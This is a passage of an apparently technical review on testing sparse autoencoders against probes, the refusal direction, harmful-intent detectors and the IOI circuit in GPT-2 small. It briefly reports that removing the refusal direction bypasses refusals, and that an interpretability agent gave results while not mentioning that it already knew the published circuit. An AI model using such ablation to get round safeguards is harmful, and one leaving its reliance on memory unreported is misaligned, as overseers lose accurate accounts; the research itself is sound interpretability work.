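coverage = average over properties g of [ the highest F1 that any latent achieves for g ]

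The second metric, board reconstruction, can use several latents to predict one property. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent that indicated a property with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents was active, then calculated F1 for the whole predicted board. The table gives the best scores they obtained.

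| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction when several latents split one property between them. Suppose four latents are each active only on a different quarter of the positions with a white knight on f3. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4, and coverage for this property is also 0.4. Together they are active on all of these positions and no others, so F1 under the reconstruction rule is 1. The SAEs thus captured most of the board, but often without a single latent for each piece and square.

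Coverage also depends on how common a property is. A latent that is active at every position has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a property that holds at a fraction p of positions, which is already 0.33 when p is 20%. This probably helps explain the 0.27 in the bottom row.

Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations. This may be right, but the reconstruction rule puts SAEs at a disadvantage because it uses only latents with at least 95% precision, while a probe can combine weak evidence from all 512 entries of the activation. The researchers warn that another rule for reading the board might give qualitatively different results. Training a probe on the SAE's reconstructions would have separated information the SAE lost from information the rule missed.

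The metrics also don't count properties outside the researchers' list. One chess latent was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. No label for a single square can match this latent, although such a threat seems like a sensible thing for a chess model to represent.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs reveal more about Othello-GPT than probes do. It maps the squares that each method singled out. The SAE maps had clear patterns, such as edges and corners, while the probe maps looked scattered. This contrast could come entirely from a difference in what was counted. The SAE maps show how many latents classify a square's state with an AUC above 0.7, while the probe maps show how many neurons have weights with a cosine similarity above 0.2 to the probe's direction.

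### The refusal direction

For language models, one well-established reference result is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. It is the difference between two average activations at the end of an instruction:

r = (average h on harmful instructions) − (average h on harmless instructions)

Removing this direction from the activations tends to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The direction therefore affects the model's behavior, which makes it a better reference result than most probes.

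Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, asked whether SAEs could rebuild it. They computed r from 64 pairs of instructions, then computed it again from the SAE's reconstructions. Since ĥ = Dz + c, the constant c cancels, which leaves

r̂ = D × (average z on harmful instructions − average z on harmless instructions)

The entries of the difference in brackets show how much each latent contributes to the reconstructed direction.

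Two SAEs were trained on a middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. Both had 32,768 latents, the same settings and 400 million tokens of training text. One used text from the Pile, a general collection, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots.

The chat SAE did modestly better on the standard measure of quality, explaining 81% of the variance in activations on chat data, compared with 75% for the Pile SAE. But on the refusal direction, the Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's three most important latents were also easy to relate to refusal: two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. But one of the Pile SAE's top three responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

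Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE with a limited number of latents to learn one for them. The best match they found in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including words such as "bomb". The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on chat text with the base model reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model.

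A researcher who had tested only the Pile SAE would have recorded a failure, and might have wrongly blamed SAEs in general or wrongly doubted the refusal direction. But when a match comes from switching the training text, the agreement is partly built in, as it is when an SAE is tuned to existing probes.

Kissane and colleagues therefore also removed the direction of the best latent from every layer and token position while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's latent bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing r. Much of the evidence for r had come from this kind of test. They didn't measure whether the removal damaged the model's other abilities. They had also trained only one SAE on each dataset, for one small model, so differences between training runs could account for some of the results.

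### Four regimes in which SAEs might help

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve on probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

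To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever scores best on validation data. The baseline methods, all trained on raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers then added SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents and checked whether the chosen method did better on test data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test.

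With up to 1,024 training examples and no special difficulties, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly as a result. Adding an option can lower test scores because a method sometimes gets the best validation score by luck.

Plentiful clean data leave little room for improvement, so the researchers also tested four harder regimes.

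| Regime | What they changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | The practitioner's choice with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | The practitioner's choice with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe and logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on eight tasks | One SAE probe and logistic regression |

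SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting in the first three regimes. In the fourth, they often did worse than logistic regression.

A latent can agree with a label on one kind of text but not another, as one failure in the fourth regime shows. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. It had apparently learned the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, and testing on English sentences alone couldn't reveal the difference.

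An earlier Anthropic project had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But these SAE probes used the whole prompt, while the probes they were compared with used only its last token. When the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

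*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on a baseline. Newer types of SAE didn't clearly help either. Across eight designs, from ReLU to Matryoshka, average scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

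These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to build better classifiers, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the model's features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Detecting harmful intent

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar comparison on a single task and also tested containment directly. They trained classifiers to detect whether a user wanted a chat version of Gemma 2 9B to help with something harmful. The training prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The hardest test used other datasets, other jailbreaks and harmless requests that mention harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capital letters.

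They expected SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. If harmful intent depends on a few simple concepts, a classifier restricted to a few latents should find those concepts and have little capacity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe generalized better than the SAE probe, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fit the training data and worked well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap, which supports Kissane and colleagues on the importance of training text but also shows that training text doesn't explain the whole gap.

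The team trained linear probes on the SAE reconstructions to test whether the SAEs had lost the information. The table shows how far the AUC of these probes fell below that of a probe on the raw activations.

| SAE | New prompts of a familiar kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

So the SAEs as a whole contained almost everything a probe needed for familiar prompts, even though no single latent did, but they had lost information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts. If the team had tested only familiar prompts, the reconstructions would have looked nearly complete.

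Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions or have learned them badly. It may also represent spurious correlations as well as it represents the real signal, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the real signal. The team suspects a mixture of these causes, only some of which would be faults of the SAE.

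Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave fundamental research on them a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar results. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), for example, report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE latents at recognizing answerable questions. The decision seems reasonable as a choice of what to work on. But Smith and colleagues also write that they had become less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If an optimal SAE shouldn't, then an SAE's losing to a probe is not good evidence that its latents are wrong.

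### AxBench and two replies

A latent can also be useful for steering, which means changing activations to push the model's output toward a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detection and steering in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of SAE latents, and another language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Methods that learn from labels had 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

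For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by producing gibberish that mentions the concept.

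Taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best methods for detection. Prompting was best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were "not competitive" on either test.

Using concepts from the SAEs' own descriptions makes their score depend on whether the descriptions are right, even though it might seem to favor SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognized places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although a language model had described it as tracking the names of researchers and scientific authors. Testing that latent against its description would make the SAE look as though it had learned nothing useful.

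In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the tags that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent and tag, they predicted the tag whenever the latent was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens, then calculated an F1 score adjusted for how common the tag was. They discarded latents with little apparent influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches. This is k-sparse probing with k = 1, except that the aim is to name each latent.

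The latents Jørgensen and Hansen chose steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. They call this a partial rebuttal, which is fair. The result shows that some latents steer much better than their published descriptions suggested, but not that an SAE has a good latent for any given concept, because they kept only the best matches, while Wu and colleagues tested a sample of concepts.

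Their result also supports validation by agreement in one respect. The researchers report that latents chosen only for their agreement with the tags, without the filter for influence on the output, still often caused the model to write about the matching tag. Agreement with the tags therefore predicted the effect of an intervention, at least for the closest matches.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, blame the design of the SAEs instead. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs one latent for positive sentiment and another for negative sentiment. Suppose these have perpendicular directions u and v of equal length. The difference between average activations on positive and negative reviews then points along u − v, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with u and −0.71 with v. An SAE could therefore capture the reference direction with two latents together, without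 any single latent matching it closely.

Zhu and colleagues modified the TopK design to keep the k activations with the largest absolute values, which allows latents to be negative. One latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report that the modified design matches or sometimes beats the difference between averages across four language models and seven probing and steering tasks. If independent groups confirm this, part of the earlier gap came from requiring latents to be non-negative rather than from learning without labels.

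SAEs could also be useful where there are no labels with which to train a probe. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, detected illegal moves by measuring how far Othello-GPT's activations shifted from one move to the next. The AUC was about 0.68 on raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight types of SAE. Linear probes trained on labelled moves also separated legal from illegal moves accurately, but the shift-based detector did not need examples of illegal moves. The improvement is little evidence of whether individual latents are features, since the detector uses only the overall distance between two sets of latent activations.

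### When the labels are at fault

Two of the datasets in Kantamneni and colleagues' study turned out to have flaws, with opposite effects on the comparison between latents and probes.

One dataset was CoLA, a collection of English sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text had a mediocre AUC of 0.76 on it, but many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the label did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority more often than a logistic regression did. This makes sense because the regression, unlike the SAE, had learned from the faulty labels.

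Overall, however, the latent and the regression were about equally accurate when judged by the models' verdict, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences with sound labels. The verdict isn't ground truth either, since native speakers who checked CoLA's labels disagreed with only 13% of them. Still, bad labels probably explain part of the latent's low score.

The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent told them apart with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on periods and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe for the same task on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too was most active on punctuation. Both the latent and the probe were responding to punctuation rather than to a machine's style of writing, which is a real case of the shared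 error that exclamation marks would cause in film reviews.

Smith and colleagues found a similar spurious correlation in their data on harmful intent. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they compared. The linear probes therefore learned from data that SAEs had helped to clean, and they would presumably have done worse on unfamiliar prompts without that cleaning.

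## Sparse autoencoders checked against known circuits

A published circuit is a stricter test of an SAE than a probe is, because it describes information that the model uses and specifies which components detect something, which pass it on and which produce the output. An SAE can capture one of these steps and miss the next.

Researchers usually check sparse autoencoders against the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. IOI has become popular partly because much is already known about it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of sparse features in the same model, lists the existing circuit literature among the reasons for choosing the task.

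### The indirect object identification circuit

Sun and Toneva used this task to compare model families. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3% of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

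A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
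| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the final position and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching. Ordinary patching of a head changes everything downstream, so it can't distinguish a head that writes to the output from one that acts through other heads. Path patching replaces a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen target. The researchers took the replacement from a prompt with the same template but three unrelated names, none repeated. If the logit difference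 falls, the route carried information the model needed.

When the output was the target, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused the largest falls (9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). On average, these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed names through each head's output weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

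The researchers next traced the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend, to the four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name repeats and a stronger one for where it first occurs. The researchers then traced these signals back to the duplicate token and induction heads.

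### What the published circuit leaves out

When Wang and colleagues kept only their circuit and replaced everything else in the attention layers with average activations, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's. By this measure the circuit is fairly faithful. But they also wanted it to be complete, meaning that disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model should have the same effect. Writing F for the average logit difference, they required that

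|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

Disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup name movers took over. A circuit that left out these backups could look faithful with every head active but fail, unlike the model, once the name movers were disabled. The published circuit passed for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

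The circuit also leaves the role of the MLP blocks mostly unexplained. GPT-2 small can't do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are disabled, but Wang and colleagues left studying them to future work. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

GPT-2 small's measured accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%, far below 99.3%, probably because the 99.3% figure compares only the two names, while the 79.7% figure counts a prompt as wrong if any word other than the correct name ranks first. The circuit covers only the choice between the names, so an SAE latent that explains why the model sometimes prefers a word like "the" would have no counterpart in it.

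### Validation by rediscovery

Despite these gaps, researchers often validate a method for finding circuits by running it on IOI and counting how many of the published heads it returns. Conmy and colleagues did this in 2023 with ACDC, an algorithm that disables parts of the model one at a time and discards those whose removal changes a chosen metric by less than a threshold. ACDC missed the negative name movers and the previous token heads unless the threshold was so low that it also kept many unrelated heads.

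That account of ACDC comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024), which proposes a much faster method. O'Neill and Bui train an SAE on the head outputs from only ten prompts. Five are ordinary IOI prompts, and in the other five a third name replaces the second "John", so there is no right answer. For each head and prompt, they record only which latent is most active. A head is a candidate for the circuit if its most active latent on the ordinary prompts is often one that is never most active on the altered prompts.

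The whole process takes seconds, while ACDC can take hours. On IOI, it was better than ACDC and two older methods at ranking the published heads above the others. It also found both negative name movers and one of the previous token heads.

These results are impressive for ten examples, but they are weaker evidence about SAEs than they seem. The SAE had 200 latents, fewer than the 768 entries of its input, and nobody interpreted them. The method detects a change in a head's output when the name no longer repeats, which could also happen in a head that has no effect on the answer.

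O'Neill and Bui also set the cutoff for their final circuit by maximizing F1 against the published circuit, which isn't possible for a task without one. The best cutoff was about the same for IOI and a second task, so it may carry over to other tasks. Even so, their IOI circuit had 40 heads, of which at most 26 (65%) can be in the published circuit.

A score based on overlap counts every extra head as an error, though it is hard to say whether they are mistakes when the standard is incomplete. The second task used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The method selected 29 heads, while O'Neill and Bui count 9 in the published circuit. Some of the extra heads were in the last two layers, where the published account attributes the work to MLP blocks. The published circuit may be missing these heads, or the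 method, which covers only attention heads, may have attributed work to them that is done elsewhere.

### Overlap and faithfulness

A circuit can also be faithful without closely matching the published one. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit with 13 of their 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and a few others, so its Jaccard index with the full circuit is 0.5. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46.

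A circuit can also overlap heavily with the published one and still be unfaithful. Removing only the four S-inhibition heads from the published circuit gives a Jaccard index of 22/26, or 0.85, but little would then steer the name movers away from "John", so the remaining circuit would probably do the task badly. Two methods can therefore match the published heads equally well but differ greatly in faithfulness if one misses a few heads that matter.

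This is a practical worry for fast methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching instead of carrying it out. Edge attribution patching, the best-known such method, has the same weakness as gradient times input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed a version based on integrated gradients in 2024, as O'Neill and Bui describe, and called for "going beyond circuit overlap" in their paper's subtitle.

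Faithfulness scores also depend on how they are measured. O'Neill and Bui tested the published IOI circuit by replacing the excluded heads' activations with those from prompts with the subject's name swapped, rather than with averages. The circuit's logit difference was 4.11, or 116% of the full model's 3.55, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured 87%. Two circuits' faithfulness scores are comparable only if the researchers replaced the excluded parts in the same way.

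### When the answer is already known

Rediscovery has a further problem if the new method includes a language model, which may have been trained on the published answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments to work out what each component of a circuit does. They gave it the components of six published circuits, and another language model judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human experts.

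Claude never mentioned recognizing the task while working on it, but when asked about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described their roles.

To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then fell substantially. The agent therefore did use the experiments, but its stable accuracy at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or patterns that survived the noise. Memory is also a concern when a language model describes SAE latents that are active on IOI prompts, since it could easily recall the label "name mover".

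Some of the agent's disagreements with the literature were evidence against the earlier findings. For example, earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues also tested the published groupings of heads without relying on descriptions of them. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, where a positive score means heads are mostly more interchangeable within their group than with heads in the nearest other group. The published IOI grouping in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, and random groupings averaged −0.28. For a task about colored objects in GPT-2 medium, the published grouping scored only 0.02. The IOI roles are therefore far better than arbitrary ones,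 and a better standard than the roles in some other circuits.

### Supervised dictionaries

Matching heads does not show whether an SAE's latents correspond to the information that passes between those heads. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by using the circuit to build the dictionary that an ideal SAE might learn.

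According to the published circuit, three attributes of a prompt matter: the indirect object's name, the subject's name and which of them comes first. For each value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues computed a vector from the activations at a given place in the circuit:

u(indirect object = Mary) = (average activation when the indirect object is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

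They then approximated each activation as a sum:

h ≈ overall average + u(indirect object) + u(subject) + u(order)

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction with three active latents, except that the researchers know what each vector represents. To make the model act as if the prompt had contained "Mike" instead of "Mary", they subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Mike.

They applied three tests, first to this supervised dictionary and then to SAEs.

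| Test | Procedure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Replace activations with their reconstructions. Separately, remove the reconstructions and keep only the average and the error. | The model still does the task in the first case and fails in the second. |
| Control | Change one attribute by swapping a few dictionary vectors. | The model predicts the same token as when it receives the real activation from a prompt with that change. |
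| Interpretability | Find the attribute value, or combination of values, that best predicts when each latent is active, using F1. Then remove or swap latents on the basis of these descriptions. | Latents have high F1, and the interventions have the effects their descriptions imply. |

Testing the supervised dictionary first was essential because the attributes came from a circuit that might have been wrong. The dictionary passed, with edits that agreed with the real change more than 80% of the time wherever the test was informative. The test was less informative for the subject's name because making no edit often gave the same prediction as the real change.

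The control test needs a safeguard. Suppose an SAE had one latent for every combination of the three attributes. Swapping a single latent would then replace everything the activation encodes about the prompt, so the edit would work without the SAE having separated the attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. With dᵢ as a latent's direction, zᵢ as its activation and c as the decoder's constant, the latent's share is

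share(i) = (zᵢ dᵢ)·(ĥ − c) / ‖ĥ − c‖²

The shares of all active latents add up to 1. An edit that removes a share close to 1 has overwritten the activation.

### How the SAEs did at first

The first SAEs used the original ReLU design. One set was trained on IOI prompts and another on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. The researchers chose whichever latents worked best for each edit, to avoid penalizing an SAE for dividing the information differently.

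The SAEs trained on IOI prompts were worse than the supervised dictionary at approximating the activations, but not drastically worse. Edits to their latents could change the order of the names but changed the indirect object only slightly, even with up to six latents where the supervised dictionary needed two. The SAEs trained on web text did much worse. Edits often needed 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and some of these edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

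The same web-text SAEs did well on the descriptive part of the third test. Many latents had a high F1 for some attribute or combination of attributes, and Makelov and colleagues found that the latents at every head fit that head's published role. A researcher who compared only descriptions would have reported that the SAEs recovered the circuit. The control test, however, suggests that these latents didn't capture enough of the information to change the model's behavior.

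One failure came from a small difference in vector length. The queries of name mover 10.0 encode both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs trained on IOI prompts reliably learned latents for individual indirect objects in these queries, but few for individual subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, and as the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned more latents for subjects. Reconstruction error depends on length, so training favors the longer vectors even when the model relies on both names equally. A circuit step may therefore be real and important even if an SAE has no latent for it.

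### Better-tuned SAEs

Makelov and colleagues had not initially searched hard for good SAEs, and their result changed when they did. In follow-up work, they tried several sparsity penalties, saved each SAE at many points in training and kept the version whose edits best matched the real change in activations. They also tried gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from the size of its activation, and TopK SAEs. In the final version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reported that gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary at control. Edits with these SAEs removed one latent and added one, as the supervised edits did.

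A different activation rule and a better search were enough for SAEs to separate the variables in the IOI circuit, so the first failure was largely due to design and tuning. Anyone who had stopped at the first results could have wrongly concluded that SAEs can't separate them. A negative result of this kind is convincing only if the researchers put serious effort into the SAE.

However, part of the later success came from how the researchers chose and configured the SAEs. They chose the ReLU and gated SAEs by a measure closely related to the test itself. They didn't search this way for the TopK SAEs, but they set k to 3 to match the number of active vectors in the supervised dictionary, which came from the circuit. Neither the measure nor this way of setting k is available for a behavior that nobody has studied.

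The successful SAEs were also trained on IOI prompts, which differ mainly in names, places, objects and order. The ReLU SAEs trained on web text still did worse in the final version. Most SAEs that researchers download and use were trained on general text, so this result shows more about what SAE training can find in favorable conditions than about what those SAEs contain.

Two measures of agreement also conflicted in the follow-up. Gated SAEs edited the model better than ReLU SAEs, but their latents had somewhat lower cosine similarity to the supervised vectors. Choosing an SAE by that similarity would therefore have favored the type that was worse at editing. Similarity was generally fairly low for the order of the names, perhaps because the SAEs split this attribute among several latents.

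Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the attributes themselves and that the prompts are artificial. They tried other attributes but found none that were better. But a supervised dictionary can pass all three tests and still describe an attribute wrongly if a different description fits every prompt equally well.

### An SAE that revised the circuit

This seems to have happened with the order of the names. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small, using general text. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector. A latent's direction therefore has a segment for each head, and the segment's norm indicates how much that head contributes to the latent.

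The researchers first ran the model on the SAEs' reconstructions to check whether these kept the information the task needs. In layers 1 to 6, the logit difference hardly changed. In layers 0, 7 and 8 it fell notably, and in the later layers it rose, but the reconstructions also distorted the model's other predictions. The S-inhibition heads and name movers are in layers 7 to 11, so these SAEs couldn't reproduce the whole circuit. The researchers concentrated on layer 5, which contains induction heads.

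At the second "John", hundreds of layer 5 latents were active on at least one of 100 prompts. The researchers switched them off one at a time, which lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average for only three of them. All three were active on repeated names and came mainly from head 5.5, one of the published induction heads, so up to this point the SAE results matched the circuit.

But two of the latents were active when the repeated name had first appeared before the word "and", and the third was active when the name had first appeared after it. Wang and colleagues had shown that the circuit uses a signal about the position of the first "John", but not what the signal encodes. In prompts like "When Mary and John", the first name is always the one before "and". A latent for "first name" and a latent for "name before 'and'" would therefore get the same F1 against the order attribute,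 so agreement on such prompts can't distinguish them.

Kissane and colleagues distinguished between them by patching, without using the SAE. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the name. Only the name's position relative to "and" stayed the same. This preserved about 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. When the replacement outputs came from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", just 43% remained. "Alongside" is rarer in this position, which might explain some of the drop, but the first set of prompts differed far more from the originals and reduced the logit difference much less.

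The latents also suggest that the name "S-inhibition" describes only part of what these heads do. The researchers traced how S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the attention of name mover 9.9. The head lowers attention to the subject, as published, when the subject comes after "and", but raises attention to the indirect object when the subject comes before "and". Anyone scoring the SAE against the published role would count a latent for this second effect as a mismatch, even though the published role needs correcting.

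## Agreement that random baselines also reach

Agreement with an earlier result supports a method only if a method that found nothing real would be unlikely to match that result. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and researchers usually report the one that best matches a probe, so some match is likely whatever the SAE has learned. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much better the match is than one produced by chance.

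### The best match in a random dictionary

Take a sentiment probe's direction in Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and compare it with a random direction. Their cosine similarity averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The chance that it exceeds t is at most exp(−dt²/2), where d is the number of entries. Among m random directions, the expected number that exceed t is at most m times this, which falls to one at

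t = √(2 ln m / d)

The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on this model had 73,728 latents. Among that many random directions, the best cosine similarity with the probe is about √(22.4/2304), or 0.1, which is far below Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7 for matching latents.

Chance alignment has a larger effect when researchers compare predictions rather than directions. Suppose a probe's average scores for positive and negative reviews are five standard deviations apart, and activations otherwise vary equally in every direction. A direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with the probe's direction then separates the reviews by half a standard deviation. A classifier using only this direction is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing on new reviews wouldn't expose the problem, because the direction really is slightly aligned with sentiment, even though the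 alignment arose by chance.

Random baselines reach higher agreement on real activations because these activations vary mostly along a few directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 78% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. For example, suppose activations have 23 uncorrelated entries, the first with a variance of 78 and the others with a variance of 1 each. Suppose also that two directions have only 1 or −1 as entries, and their signs match in the first entry and in 11 of the other 22. Their cosine similarity is (12 − 11)/23, or 0.04, so they are nearly perpendicular. But the scores they give to texts correlate at (78 + 11 − 11)/100, or 0.78, because both scores mostly reflect the first entry.

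Cosine similarities also rise if the random directions are concentrated in the same few dimensions as the activations. If both lay entirely within the same 100 dimensions, the formula would give 0.47 instead of 0.1. The chance level therefore depends on the model, the layer and the measure of agreement, so researchers usually have to measure it by randomizing part of the setup and repeating the whole comparison.

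### Randomized networks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2018 by randomizing a network's weights and producing its saliency maps again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites their work as evidence that such maps can still look plausible after randomization. Randomizing the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map that looks equally good afterwards is not evidence of what the network learned. It may look right because the outline of the object is already in the image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, used saliency methods as a case study of how relying on intuition had misled the field.

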